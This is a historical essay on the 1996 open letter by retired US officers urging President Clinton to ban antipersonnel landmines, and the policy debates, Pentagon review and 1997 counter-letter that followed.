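# The 1996 Open Letter by Retired US Officers for a Landmine Ban, and Military Support for Limits on Weapons

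## Antipersonnel mines and the American debate before April 1996

On 3 April 1996 the New York Times carried a full-page open letter in which fifteen retired American generals and admirals urged President Bill Clinton to lead the way to a total and permanent ban on antipersonnel mines. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the 1991 Gulf War. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation (VVAF), a humanitarian group, organised the letter and paid for the page. People remember the letter mainly for its signatories, who had commanded American soldiers and disagreed with the standard objection that such soldiers would die without the weapon. In *Influence and Outcome*, a master's thesis on the affair, Chester (1999) called the letter the high-water mark of the public effort to change US policy. The United States did not sign the 1997 treaty banning the weapon, but the letter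 is still an obvious precedent for campaigners who want military support for limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

### What the weapons do

According to the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), antipersonnel mines kill or disable soldiers on foot, antitank mines work against vehicles, and some munitions combine the two. An antipersonnel mine goes off when somebody steps on it, catches a tripwire or comes close enough. An antitank mine should need far more than a person's weight to set it off. A soldier watching the ground decides when to fire a command-detonated weapon. The best-known American example is the Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction. If a soldier rigs it to a tripwire, the victim sets it off, and it effectively becomes an antipersonnel mine.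 The American proposals of 1995 and 1996 covered explosives that the victim sets off, but not antitank mines or command-detonated weapons.

Armies lay minefields to hinder attackers as well as to kill them. According to the National Research Council, mines turn the ground to the defender's advantage, but the defender must also cover them with fire. Attackers who meet a minefield slow down, or turn towards ground where the defender's guns are already aimed. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, summarising the US Army's field manual, adds that a minefield can fragment an attack and disrupt the enemy's command. Antipersonnel mines also protected antitank mines, which were at first easy to lift by hand. In the years after the First World War, armies began to plant antipersonnel mines among them to keep enemy engineers away. Mines also let a small force hold more ground, which mattered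 to an army that was shrinking after the Cold War.

It is harder to say how much mines helped in practice. The Congressional Research Service cites Army simulations and exercises in which advanced mines lowered friendly casualties and raised enemy ones by a factor of two. Those results were the Army's own and came out in 1994, while it was lobbying against a moratorium. In a speech of 5 March 1996, in the Congressional Record (1996), Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, the chief advocate of a ban in Congress, put American casualties from mines at over 24,000 in the Second World War, over 2,400 in Korea and over 7,400 in Vietnam. Some of those men had walked into their own side's minefields, and the Viet Cong dug up American mines and laid them again. But these totals do not show how many soldiers American mines saved, so neither they nor the Army's results establish how useful the mines were.

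Much of the American debate was about self-destructing mines, then called "smart" mines, which blow themselves up after a set period. "Dumb" mines have no such feature and can stay live for years. American scatterable mines, which aircraft, artillery or vehicles spread over an area, could be set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. As a backup, they ran on a battery that died within about two months and left them inert. An Army officer told the Congressional Research Service that the two features together worked more than 99.9 percent of the time. Leahy, speaking in September 1995, assumed that 2 or 3 percent might fail, and recalled that many such mines had failed to self-destruct in the Gulf War. Armies scatter these mines by the thousand. Out of 10,000, a failure rate of 0.1 percent leaves ten live mines in the ground, and a rate of 3 percent leaves three hundred. Leahy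 also objected that even a reliable smart mine, while it is live, kills a child as readily as a soldier.

### Why mines go on killing

A dumb mine, unlike a rifle, stays dangerous after the soldiers go home, and often no map or fence shows where it lies. Some armies and guerrillas had also mined wells, roads and fields to drive people out or starve them. The Congressional Research Service put the price of a mine as low as $3 and the cost of clearing one at $300 to $1,000. Cambodia had exported food before 1970 but was importing it by the mid-1990s, and mines had made its two most productive provinces largely unusable. Physicians for Human Rights used surgical logbooks from Cambodian hospitals to estimate that one person in every 236 had been hospitalized after stepping on a mine.

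The global figures were much less certain than the speeches suggested, because nobody had counted the mines or the victims. The White House's *U.S. Policy on a Landmine Control Regime* (1994) gave more than 85 million mines in 62 countries and about 800 casualties a month. By 1995 Leahy was quoting a State Department figure of 26,000 casualties a year, or nearly 2,200 a month. Armies and militias were still laying mines far faster than deminers were clearing them. By Leahy's account, they laid 2 million or more in each of the two years before September 1995, while deminers lifted about 100,000 a year.

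### Protocol II and the failure at Vienna

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework with separate protocols for different weapons, was the only treaty that dealt specifically with mines. Its Protocol II, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), did not outlaw any type of mine. It forbade armies to aim mines at civilians or use them indiscriminately. In towns where no fighting was under way or about to start, an army could lay mines by hand only close to an enemy military objective, or with protection for civilians such as fences, sentries or warning signs. It could scatter mines from a distance only in areas that contained military objectives, and only if it could record their location accurately or if each mine had a mechanism to neutralise it.

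The protocol had many loopholes. Armies had to record "pre-planned" minefields but only to "endeavour" to record the others. They had to warn civilians of scattered mines "unless circumstances do not permit". After the fighting, the parties had to try to agree on clearance, but nobody was obliged to clear anything. The protocol did not apply to civil wars, where much of the harm occurred, and it had no means of checking compliance. Chester records that the State Department nonetheless thought it struck a fair balance between military need and humanitarian concern. Its rules were roughly those American doctrine already contained, so the department had little reason to complain. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, counted only 57 ratifications by the end of 1995, none of them by Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique or Somalia.

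At France's request, the UN called a conference to review the convention, and it opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. The American delegation wanted Protocol II to cover civil wars, require every mine to be detectable and every scattered mine to self-destruct, and include a system of verification. It did not propose a ban. After three weeks, the delegates had not changed Protocol II. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (1996), they had stalled on detectability, self-destruction, and how long states should have to make their stocks comply.

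Requiring mines to be detectable and to self-destruct would cost a good deal of money. Mine detectors detect metal, so a state with millions of plastic mines in store would have to rework or replace them, and many states did not make self-destructing, or "smart", mines. In a New York Times story that Leahy placed in the Congressional Record (1996), Raymond Bonner wrote that China and Russia, each with more than 100 million mines, led the resistance to a rule that would allow only smart mines.

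The United Nations blamed the failure on too many proposals and too little time. In *International Law And Land Mines*, Wimmers (1996), who worked on mine clearance for the UN's humanitarian department, pointed to "unbridgeable differences" and delegations with very little room to negotiate. That explanation seems more accurate. In January 1996 the delegates met in Geneva for a week to discuss only those three technical questions and still could not agree; proposals for the transition period ranged from three years to seventeen. They left the rest for a final session, due to open on 22 April.

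The Vienna conference did produce one agreement, a new protocol that banned lasers designed to blind. No army had yet used such a weapon. It was much harder to reach agreement on mines because they were already in arsenals and war plans all over the world.

### From a clinic in Cambodia to the Senate

The American campaign grew out of medical work. Bobby Muller, a Marine lieutenant, was shot through the spine in Vietnam in 1969 and paralysed from the chest down. He founded Vietnam Veterans of America, a membership organisation, in 1978 and left it in 1980 to start the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation (VVAF), according to an Army Times profile in the Congressional Record (1997). Chester often credits the older body with the foundation's work. In 1991 VVAF began fitting artificial limbs in Cambodia, and Muller later said that thousands of patients had turned his general awareness of the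 mine problem into a commitment to the victims. VVAF then joined five other groups, from the United States, France, Germany and Britain, to launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *I believe it is possible for ordinary people to achieve extraordinary things*.

In 1992 Muller went to Leahy and to Representative Lane Evans of Illinois. He told them that VVAF could go on treating the injured, but somebody had to deal with the source of the injuries. Leahy needed little persuading. In 1988, at a field hospital on the border of Honduras and Nicaragua, he had met a boy who had lost a leg to a mine, and had then set up a government fund to pay for artificial limbs.

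Leahy began with exports. A free-standing bill of July 1992 did not pass, but he attached its substance, a one-year moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines, to that year's defence authorisation act, which President George H. W. Bush signed. In 1993 Congress extended the moratorium for three more years. It cost the United States almost nothing, since the State Department had approved only ten commercial export licences for such mines in the previous ten years, worth $980,000 in all. The department itself thought the moratorium would have little practical effect. Leahy wanted it to set an example for other governments, and he told the Senate that by September 1995, 28 countries had stopped all or most of their exports. It is difficult to establish how many of them were following the American lead, because the international campaign was pressing them at the same time.

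At the UN General Assembly on 26 September 1994, Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines. He was the first president to put that goal on the foreign policy agenda, though American forces still used the mines and planned to keep using them. He proposed an international control regime as a first step, and the White House was careful to call elimination the ultimate goal. Meanwhile, the administration promoted smart mines as a replacement for dumb ones and said that elimination would go fastest once "viable and humane alternatives" existed. Leahy complained in the Congressional Record (1995) that the administration was emphasizing "eventual" rather than "elimination". His complaint was fair, because there was no date and the Pentagon would in effect decide when an alternative was good enough.

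The military opposed Leahy's next amendment, which barred American forces from using antipersonnel mines for one year, starting three years after it became law. It made exceptions for international borders and demilitarised zones, and for antitank mines and command-detonated weapons. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, wrote to members of the House committee on the armed forces to oppose it. He argued that it would rule out the self-destructing systems altogether, because they mixed antitank and antipersonnel mines. The Boston Globe replied that the amendment spared antitank mines, which was true but did not address his point about munitions that held both.

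The Senate had passed the amendment in August 1995 by 67 votes to 27, and it stayed in the bill after negotiations with the House. Clinton signed the bill on 12 February 1996, according to both Leahy and the Congressional Research Service; Chester's "early March" appears to be a mistake. The amendment was one section of a foreign aid spending bill, so his signature is weak evidence of what he thought about mines.

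### March 1996

American troops began arriving in Bosnia in December 1995 as part of a NATO force. The country had an estimated three million mines in the ground, and the Army advised its soldiers not to step on anything unpaved. Leahy counted 42 NATO mine casualties there by the middle of March, including seven deaths. In January, on the president's plane on the way to visit the troops, Senator Charles Robb, a former Marine officer, told fellow passengers how a mine in Vietnam had killed an engineer a few yards in front of him. The search party found one boot with a foot in it. Shalikashvili was on the plane and, according to a lawmaker who was there, listened closely.

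Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, returned from Angola in early March and wrote a confidential letter to Shalikashvili and Defense Secretary William Perry. She told them that current policy would not get rid of antipersonnel mines "within our lifetimes". A supporter of the ban who had a copy read parts of it to Bonner. Muller later repeated a story from Albright that Clinton had written "I agree with you" in the margin, but this account is second-hand at best.

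Bonner's article ran on the front page on 17 March. It reported that Shalikashvili had met the service chiefs the week before and ordered a review of the military's opposition to a ban. A senior Pentagon official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate all anti-personnel land mines". Shalikashvili had lobbied against a one-year moratorium only months earlier. At the same meeting, the chiefs of the Army and the Marine Corps objected that they needed mines on the border between North and South Korea. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed the review but nothing more.

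One official, Timothy Connolly, was willing to argue for a ban under his own name. He had been an Army captain in the Gulf War and was the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon office for special operations. His office wanted to give up both smart and dumb mines, with exceptions for a few places such as Korea. Connolly accepted that mines were useful, but he told Bonner that chemical weapons were useful too, and that governments had banned them because of what they did to soldiers and civilians. Robert Sherman, an American negotiator on Protocol II, believed that engineers could build a smart mine that would destroy or disarm itself 99.7 percent of the time, but Connolly saw no evidence that the United States could make one anywhere near that reliable.

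Bonner wrote that until the review, Connolly's voice in the Pentagon had been "a lonely one." A senior officer who would not be named told Bonner that many more officers wanted to get rid of mines than the public could see. Retired officers could speak publicly, and VVAF had already spent three weeks asking them to sign a letter to the president.

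## The letter of April 1996 and the policy that followed in May

Fifteen retired officers signed the letter. An Associated Press report in The Independent, *Schwartzkopf calls for ban on mines* (1996), counted 14 generals and one admiral, and Leahy gave the same total in the Senate. Chester put the number at 14, which appears to be a mistake. *In Its Own Words* (1997), a report VVAF published jointly with Human Rights Watch, also gives 15.

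Seven of the signatories are certain. One was Schwarzkopf. Two others were General David Jones, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Carter, and General John Galvin, who had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Leahy, in a speech in the Congressional Record (1996), also named General Frederick Woerner and General Volney Warner, former heads of the US Southern Command and the US Readiness Command respectively. The other two were Lieutenant General Robert Gard, who had commanded troops in Korea and Vietnam, and Lieutenant General James Hollingsworth, who had commanded American forces in South Korea from 1973 to 1976, according to Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997). Hollingsworth was probably the most awkward signatory for the Pentagon, because Korea was where the service chiefs most wanted to keep mines. Lieutenant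 General Henry Emerson very likely signed too, since Chester mentions him among the retired officers whose support Shalikashvili sought in May.

### What the officers put their names to

The letter ran to fewer than 400 words and opened by interpreting Clinton's policy. The officers wrote that they took his goal of "eventual elimination" "to mean that you support a total ban" on production, stockpiling, sale and use. Clinton had not said he supported such a ban, but this interpretation dropped the word "eventual" and let the officers present themselves as supporting the commander-in-chief while asking him to overrule the military they had served in.

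The retired officers called a ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible". Any aid group could have said a ban was humane, but the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation (VVAF) needed generals to say it was militarily responsible.

The officers then compared mines to poison gas. They wrote that both are hard to control and often cause unintended harm, sometimes to the army using them. Mines also go on injuring farmers and children long after a war. Chester thought governments had given up little when they renounced chemical weapons, because their erratic effects made them nearly useless in battle, whereas mines worked. His objection has some force, but it concerns what an army would lose under a ban, and the officers were comparing the harm the weapons do. The comparison is weak in another way, because harm that lasts for decades is a good reason to ban dumb mines but a much weaker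 reason to ban mines that self-destruct within days. The officers asked for a total ban without mentioning self-destructing mines or Korea, which the debate in Washington over the next six weeks was mostly about.

The retired officers wrote that there were 100 million mines in the ground and gave casualties of 70 people that day, 500 that week, more than 2,000 that month and more than 26,000 that year. The casualty figures apparently all came from dividing up the State Department's annual estimate, since 70 a day comes to just over 25,500 a year and 500 a week to 26,000. In May the White House used similar numbers, 100 million mines and more than 25,000 casualties, in fact sheets attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1996). *Clinton Announces Anti-personnel Mine Ban* (Garamone, 1996) gives American officials' range for the mines as 85 to 110 million.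 By 2000 Human Rights Watch put the toll at more than 20,000 civilians a year. *Mine Ban Treaty* (Leahy, 2014) reports that new casualties had dropped significantly since the treaty. The lower numbers may reflect a real fall, an inflated estimate in 1996, or both.

The officers' main military claim, made in two sentences, was that antipersonnel mines "are not essential" because armies had such a wide range of other weapons, and that a ban would not reduce the effectiveness or safety of American forces. They cited no battle, exercise or study, so they were asking Clinton to accept the claim on their authority. That authority was considerable, but several serving officers with equal authority disagreed.

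The ban the officers requested would exempt antitank mines and "normally command-detonated" weapons such as the Claymore, which they called undeniably useful. These exemptions made it harder to accuse them of disarming the infantry, but did not address Shalikashvili's complaint from the year before about munitions that mixed antitank and antipersonnel mines. The officers also denied that a ban would be a "slippery slope" to bans on other weapons, arguing that no other weapon left such indiscriminate harm behind.

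The closing paragraph begins "We agree with and endorse these views", so someone else had evidently set out the case for the officers to approve. Chester wrote that VVAF drafted the letter. He cited no source, but the claim is quite plausible because VVAF recruited the signatories and bought the space. At least one signatory, Gard, became close to the group and later spoke as its military adviser on the radio programme Common Ground. Campaigners often draft letters for other people to sign, and this does not make the officers insincere. But the text shows only what fifteen commanders were willing to endorse, and does not describe what any of them had learned about mines in the field.

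### The reaction in April

Shalikashvili's reply appeared in the Washington Post the next day. He said that he, like everyone, wanted an end to the injuries, but that his job also required him to consider young Americans who might die on a future battlefield for lack of protective mines. "I owe it to them and their parents," he said. In Chester's view, the letter had trapped him. He could defend the policy against members of the small group of former generals and admirals, or he could join them and lose his credibility inside the government. He did neither for the moment, because his review was still under way.

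David Hackworth, a much-decorated retired colonel who wrote for Newsweek, was less careful. He praised the generals in a newspaper column and suggested that this might be their finest hour. He wrote in a Newsweek article, which Leahy placed in the Congressional Record, that in fifty years around wars he had never seen a battle in which mines "made a difference to the outcome". Like Leahy, he also objected to smart mines, which the letter had not addressed.

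Leahy told the Post that it was "no longer just us against the Defense Department". On 17 April he took the letter to the Senate floor. He said the signatories were not "wild-eyed theorists", and that anyone who thought mines were worth the devastation should listen to the men who had commanded in South Korea, Vietnam, NATO and the Gulf. He also overstated the letter's contents, claiming the generals said that mines had made their jobs "more dangerous, not safer" and that they remembered their own minefields blowing up their troops. The letter's only mention of this is a remark in brackets that mines sometimes harm the side that lays them. Emerson and others made the stronger case themselves in 1997.

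The Pentagon hardened its position the same day. Defense Secretary Perry told an audience at Georgetown University that fighting a war in Korea without mines would cost the lives of thousands of American and South Korean soldiers and tens of thousands of civilians. Timothy Connolly's superiors also told him that day to pack his things and leave by five o'clock, exactly a month after the New York Times had printed his criticism of the policy. A senior official said only that Connolly was leaving "because of policy disagreements". Leahy replied that Connolly had seen that the Pentagon's policy contradicted the president's goal and had the courage to say so.

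### From a deadline to no deadline

On 18 April the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council staff were recommending that the United States give up dumb mines in five years and all antipersonnel mines in 2010, by which time engineers might have found a replacement. A fuller account the next day added three exceptions, for Korea, the Persian Gulf and combat search and rescue. Pentagon officials called the quarrel over dates a red herring and said that critics were overlooking how much the chiefs had changed their position. Leahy called the plan "totally unacceptable". A Senate aide objected that the United States could hardly persuade other governments to renounce mines while making exceptions for itself.

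The delegates in Geneva finished revising Protocol II on 3 May. The new rules covered civil wars, required every antipersonnel mine to be detectable, and confined dumb mines to marked and monitored areas. Self-destructing mines could stay live for no more than 120 days, and their two safety features together had to work 99.9 percent of the time. American negotiators, who had not asked for a ban, got most of what they wanted. By then Germany had renounced antipersonnel mines, and Britain had announced that it would support an international ban.

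Shalikashvili's review was also complete, and its findings were surprisingly close to the letter. A Defense Department official told the New York Times that there was little concern in the Pentagon about a moratorium, except over Korea and, much less, the Gulf. "Clearly mines are not a critical part of our arsenal any longer," the official said. Yet the proposal that reached Clinton on 10 May was weaker than the April draft in one respect. It would end the use of dumb mines by the end of 1999, except in Korea and other UN-recognised demilitarised zones, but it gave no date for ending the use of smart mines. Muller said the proposal would "run a dagger through the heart" of the international campaign.

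A few days before the decision, Muller and General Jones got about ten minutes to argue with President Clinton at a White House dinner in aid of the Franklin Roosevelt memorial. Muller's group had paid $60,000 for a table. By Muller's account, Clinton said he supported a ban but was worried about a rupture with the military.

### What Clinton gave up and what he kept

Clinton announced the policy on the afternoon of 16 May, a few hours after Admiral Jeremy Boorda, the head of the Navy, died by suicide. Boorda's death dominated the evening news. In *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative*, Clinton (1996) said, "Today I am launching an international effort to ban antipersonnel landmines."

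President Clinton gave up using dumb mines, with immediate effect, except for training and for the defence of South Korea. The armed forces would withdraw the rest, more than four million, and destroy them by the end of 1999. Human Rights Watch later calculated that this was about three-quarters of the American stock of dumb mines.

The policy made large exceptions. American forces could keep using both dumb and smart mines in Korea until the threat from the North ended or alternatives became available, and American negotiators would protect that right in any treaty. Elsewhere, American forces could use smart mines, within the limits agreed at Geneva, until an international ban took effect. Clinton accepted that the ban would cover smart mines too. He wanted it "as soon as possible" but set no date.

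Clinton also promised that the Pentagon would look for alternatives to landmines and expand its mine clearance work, and that from 1999 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would report every year on whether the military still needed the exceptions. He promised a UN resolution as well, which Albright introduced on 4 November with more than six dozen co-sponsors, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US statements on landmines* (1996).

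Perry defended the Korean exception by saying that the war plan needed about a million mines. Without them, he told reporters, North Korea would probably overrun Seoul. He put military losses in the tens of thousands and thought civilian losses might reach the hundreds of thousands. Both casualty estimates were about ten times those he had given at Georgetown a month earlier. He may have had a worse scenario in mind, but estimates that vary this much are a weak basis for policy.

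### Why the letter was not enough

Leahy said the policy contained nothing new, and Chester broadly agreed, calling it "essentially no change to the status quo." He set out to explain why the campaign had lost despite having a sympathetic president, a friendly press and a cause that nobody wanted to be seen opposing. The generals had even given Clinton a defense against the charge that he was trading soldiers' lives for disarmament.

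Chester attributed the outcome mainly to the bureaucracy. He argued that the departments of State and Defense stood together on mines, whereas scholars of American foreign policy usually expect departments to fight one another, which gives outside groups a chance to find allies. In its January 1995 report *Hidden Killers*, the State Department had said that irresponsible use caused the crisis and that American forces set an example of responsible use. It held that position through Vienna and Geneva and never conceded more than the Pentagon would accept. The campaigners had nobody inside the government to advance their proposal.

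The second part of Chester's explanation concerns President Clinton, who was running for re-election against Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War. Clinton's own lack of military service was a weak point, and his advisers feared another fight like the one over gay people in the armed forces. Most of the campaigners for a ban already supported him and were unlikely to stop. Sarah Walkling of the Arms Control Association told Chester that refusing a ban would not lose Clinton any votes. Chester thought votes were only part of the reason. In his view, holding the office changes what a president will do, and Clinton decided as commander-in-chief, whatever he privately believed.

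Chester was a serving Army officer, and he thanked the Army for the chance to take the degree. He described mines as an effective "force multiplier" and Hackworth as a "part-time anti-Pentagon gasbag". He tended to treat the Pentagon's judgement as the national interest and the campaign as outside pressure on it, though none of this makes his explanation wrong. He also relied heavily on newspapers and could be careless with them. He wrote that Clinton announced the policy to reporters in the spring sunshine, but according to the official record Clinton was in Room 450 of the Old Executive Office Building.

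His claim that the bureaucracy was united is the weakest part of his argument, and his own narrative is the best evidence against it. In March, Albright and Connolly both wanted a different policy, and Shalikashvili himself seemed to be wavering. The departments united only in April, under pressure and after the letter, and the Pentagon dismissed Connolly while they were doing so. His account of Clinton's motives is more convincing, since it agrees with what Muller heard at the dinner and with Gard, who told Common Ground that once the Pentagon had objected, "the President simply echoed the Pentagon's position."

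"No change" is also too strong. In *Senate Executive Report 105-21*, senators described the policy as a unilateral moratorium on most types of antipersonnel mine. Four million mines is a large number, and the commitment to negotiate a worldwide ban was new. Chester noted that the American delegation in Geneva had not been seeking one two weeks earlier. Clinton had also dropped the exceptions for the Gulf and for search and rescue, and he had ended most use of dumb mines at once instead of in five years. In return, the Pentagon escaped the 2010 deadline for smart mines, which Chester says made up the bulk of the American inventory. The policy restricted smart mines less than existing law did, because Leahy's amendment would stop American forces from using nearly all antipersonnel mines, including smart ones, for a year from 1999. The concessions were real, but they mainly affected weapons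 that the military was fairly content to lose.

It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced this policy. Shalikashvili had ordered his review before the letter appeared, and the casualties in Bosnia, Leahy's law and the decisions of allied governments all added to the pressure for change. The officers also asked for less than many campaigners wanted. In the letter's last sentences, they urged Clinton to take the lead in efforts towards an international ban. He could fairly say that he was doing so, although a ban with an exception for Korea would not be the "total" one they had in mind.

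The letter's influence is easier to see in how officials treated its signers. Before the announcement, Shalikashvili telephoned the retired officers to ask for their endorsement, and some of them came away thinking the policy would be closer to a ban than it was. Emerson refused to come to the ceremony, in protest. Jones attended, and Clinton thanked him for his presence. Chester adds that Clinton claimed Jones's full support, but the official text of the president's remarks contains no such claim. Jones stayed on good terms with the White House and the following year became a personal adviser on mines to Clinton (1997).

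## Officers against officers in 1997, and a treaty without the United States

In June 1997 Leahy and Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska proposed a bill to end funding for new deployments of American antipersonnel mines from the start of 2000, without distinguishing smart mines from dumb ones. Canada was also preparing a treaty for signature that December, so Clinton faced two decisions about mines within months. Both camps sought help from retired officers. On 21 July, 24 retired four-star generals sent Clinton the 1997 counter-letter, which opposed the bill. VVAF and Human Rights Watch released *In Its Own Words* the same month, with statements from Hollingsworth, Gard, Emerson and others.

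### What the Army's files showed

*In Its Own Words* drew on fifteen volumes that an Army engineering agency compiled in 1972 from unit records, monthly reports, field manuals and histories of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Campaigners chose the extracts, but the Army had gathered the material for its own use two decades before the campaign began. The best-known figures still call for some caution.

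Human Rights Watch wrote that mines and booby traps caused a third of all American casualties in Vietnam, though its press release left out the booby traps. The figure came from a 1996 conference paper, not from the Army volumes. The Army counted 4,300 casualties from mines and booby traps in 1967 and 5,800 in 1968, well below the rate needed to reach the 64,000 that The Spokesman-Review gave for the whole war. The head of the Army's Mine Warfare Center thought the official count was too low because it omitted soldiers listed only as hit by fragments. Yet the count for those two years alone exceeds the 7,400 mine casualties that Leahy gave the Senate for the entire war. The one-third figure may be right, but nobody seems to have had a reliable total.

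Human Rights Watch also wrote that 90 percent of the mines and booby traps used against American troops in Vietnam were US-made or contained US parts. It credited the estimate to the Army, but the figure came from a February 1969 order of the First Marine Division that the Army had reprinted. According to the order, 90 percent of the components were American, and the enemy built most of the devices in local workshops from "U.S. duds and refuse". A ban on antipersonnel mines would not have kept dud artillery shells out of the enemy's hands. Better evidence comes from Phuoc Tuy province, where the enemy lifted 10,000 of the 30,000 antipersonnel mines in a barrier minefield and used them against the Australians who had laid it.

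In Korea the Army attributed 305 of 18,498 combat deaths and 2,401 of 72,343 woundings to mines, about 3 percent of deaths and woundings combined. An Army analyst noted that mine casualties were highest along defensive lines, and Human Rights Watch concluded that American minefields had hurt more Americans than enemy minefields. This is plausible, but North Korean soldiers also dug up American mines and laid them again behind American lines, so the location of a casualty does not show who laid the mine. One engineer officer recalled that the Eighth Army had shipped 120,000 mines to its units and could account for only 20,000. Another officer described a company that walked into its own side's mines and had sixteen men killed or wounded within minutes, several of them while trying to help the others.

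Files like these record the harm from mines more fully than the benefits, because an accident in a minefield produces a casualty report, while an attack that the enemy calls off because of a minefield usually goes unrecorded. The files do show that American forces repeatedly lost control of the weapon, a fact the Pentagon tended to leave out when it talked about responsible use.

### What the generals had seen

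The retired officers in *In Its Own Words* described their own experience, which the 1996 letter had not done. In 1993, General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, had told a defence industry symposium, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." He said he knew of no case in Korea, Southeast Asia, Panama or the Gulf in which American mines had really steered an enemy into a killing ground. His remarks are harder to dismiss because he made them well before VVAF sought out generals.

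Lieutenant General David Palmer, who had spent 35 years fighting, teaching or writing doctrine, said he had never seen a situation where using American antipersonnel mines would have been wise. Emerson believed the mines had done more harm than good in Korea and had caused a very high share of American casualties in Vietnam. VVAF had collected both statements in June 1997, so they are not a representative sample of retired generals' views. In a foreword that August, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*, Hollingsworth accepted that the mines had some military use but called it "minimal" for American forces in Korea, where they also hindered mobile warfare.

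Most of this history concerns dumb mines. An enemy has little time to steal a mine that blows itself up within hours or days, so the Vietnam experience is only weak evidence against smart mines. The mobility objection applies to both kinds. In the Gulf War, American troops advanced so fast that the Army had to warn them about live smart minefields that their own aircraft had dropped. Human Rights Watch added that mines caused 34 percent of American casualties in that war. It used this figure as evidence against smart mines, but did not separate American mines from Iraqi ones.

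The reliability of self-destructing mines was also in dispute. Clinton said that September that engineers had tested thousands of them and that all but one had worked on time, and that one was an hour late. Human Rights Watch cited court documents reporting that 40 percent of the antipersonnel mines in one American system, the Modular Pack Mine System, were hazardous duds. Both claims could be true if they concerned different mines or production batches. Timothy Connolly, who had left the Pentagon by then, said many officers had told him privately that they would never scatter such mines where their own soldiers had to operate.

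### The Red Cross study

The broadest case against the mines came from outside the United States. Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a former British combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 for the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). He found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. Armies had rarely marked and mapped their minefields as doctrine required. Infantry had often walked through them and accepted the losses. Nobody had shown that antipersonnel mines helped against rollers, ploughs or explosive hoses. He also found few historical cases to support the standard claim that antipersonnel mines protect antitank mines.

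Officers from eight countries met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions, including its rejection of self-destructing mines. By August 1997 the study had 55 military endorsements from 19 countries, but none from an American. Ten officers, one of them American, reviewed the study for the ICRC in 2004 and reaffirmed its conclusions.

Blagden worked only from open sources, and the ICRC had been calling for a ban since February 1994. At a meeting the ICRC held in January 1994, national military experts had been equally unanimous that mines were legitimate and that no viable alternative existed. The conclusions evidently depended a good deal on which officers took part. Deciding a war is also a very high standard for a weapon. A platoon commander wants to know whether a minefield will hold off an attack for the next hour, and a history of whole wars is little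 help with that. The study is stronger as a reply to governments that called the mines indispensable, since they had produced no historical research of their own.

### The counter-letter and the serving chiefs

The signatories of the 1997 counter-letter outranked those of 1996 as a group. According to *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997), they included John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Alexander Haig, a former secretary of state and NATO supreme commander; and six former commandants of the Marine Corps. They asked Clinton to resist any moratorium on self-destructing mines and called responsible use of antipersonnel mines "indispensable to the safety of our troops in many combat and peacekeeping situations". They did not ask him to bring back dumb mines, which his policy had already ended outside Korea, so that part of the 1996 argument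 was over.

The generals wrote that, according to studies, American and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35 percent without self-destructing mines. Kozaryn's account doesn't identify the studies. The 35 percent figure is the top of a range, and nobody outside the Pentagon could check it without knowing the scenario, the enemy and the weapons assumed to replace the mines. Human Rights Watch made the same complaint about the war games behind the Korea exception, because the Pentagon never published the assumptions used in them.

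The serving commanders had already written to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 July. Shalikashvili, his deputy, the service chiefs and the regional commanders all signed. Colonel John Troxell, in *Landmines: Why the Korea Exception Should Be the Rule* (2000), counted sixteen four-star officers and called it a "64-star" letter. The officers argued that self-destructing mines protected the flanks of units and made other weapons more effective, and that Congress should not take them away before a replacement was ready. They gave no data to support this judgement, but unlike the retired generals on either side, they had read the classified war plans and would have had to answer for the losses. They were also defending equipment and plans that their own services had paid for.

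Political scientists have since tested how far such interventions sway the public. In a survey experiment, Jim Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp found that opposition from senior officers reduced support for using force abroad by more than their approval increased it. In an earlier experiment, during the 2012 presidential campaign, they found that military endorsements of a candidate made little difference to most voters. Neither experiment was about banning a weapon, but if the pattern carries over, generals who warn that a ban will lead to more deaths will sway the public more than generals who say it will not.

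### The argument over Korea

Two former commanders in Korea disagreed about what a war there would look like. Hollingsworth expected a mechanised assault and thought American and South Korean forces could destroy it well north of Seoul without antipersonnel mines. General John Tilelli, who commanded in Korea in the late 1990s, told Congress that both smart and dumb mines were "absolutely vital".

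Troxell, who had been the chief of engineer plans at the allied headquarters in Seoul, explained the reasoning on Tilelli's side. The demilitarised zone is only 27 miles from Seoul, so the defenders cannot retreat to gain time. North Korea would attack through hilly country with artillery and masses of infantry, and would send in its tanks only after the infantry had opened gaps. Antipersonnel mines would slow the infantry while reinforcements arrived. Troxell cited a study estimating that mines make a defender's other weapons 1.5 to 2.5 times as effective. He concluded that the same logic held wherever outnumbered American troops might land, so policy on mines should not treat Korea as an exception.

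Human Rights Watch replied that most armies breach minefields with vehicles or explosives, against which antipersonnel mines are of little use. This argument applies well to a tank attack but poorly to the infantry attack Troxell described. Whether Korea needed the mines therefore depended on how North Korea was expected to attack, and the Army's records from 1950 supported both sides. Chinese infantry had crossed American minefields by sending men ahead to die in them.

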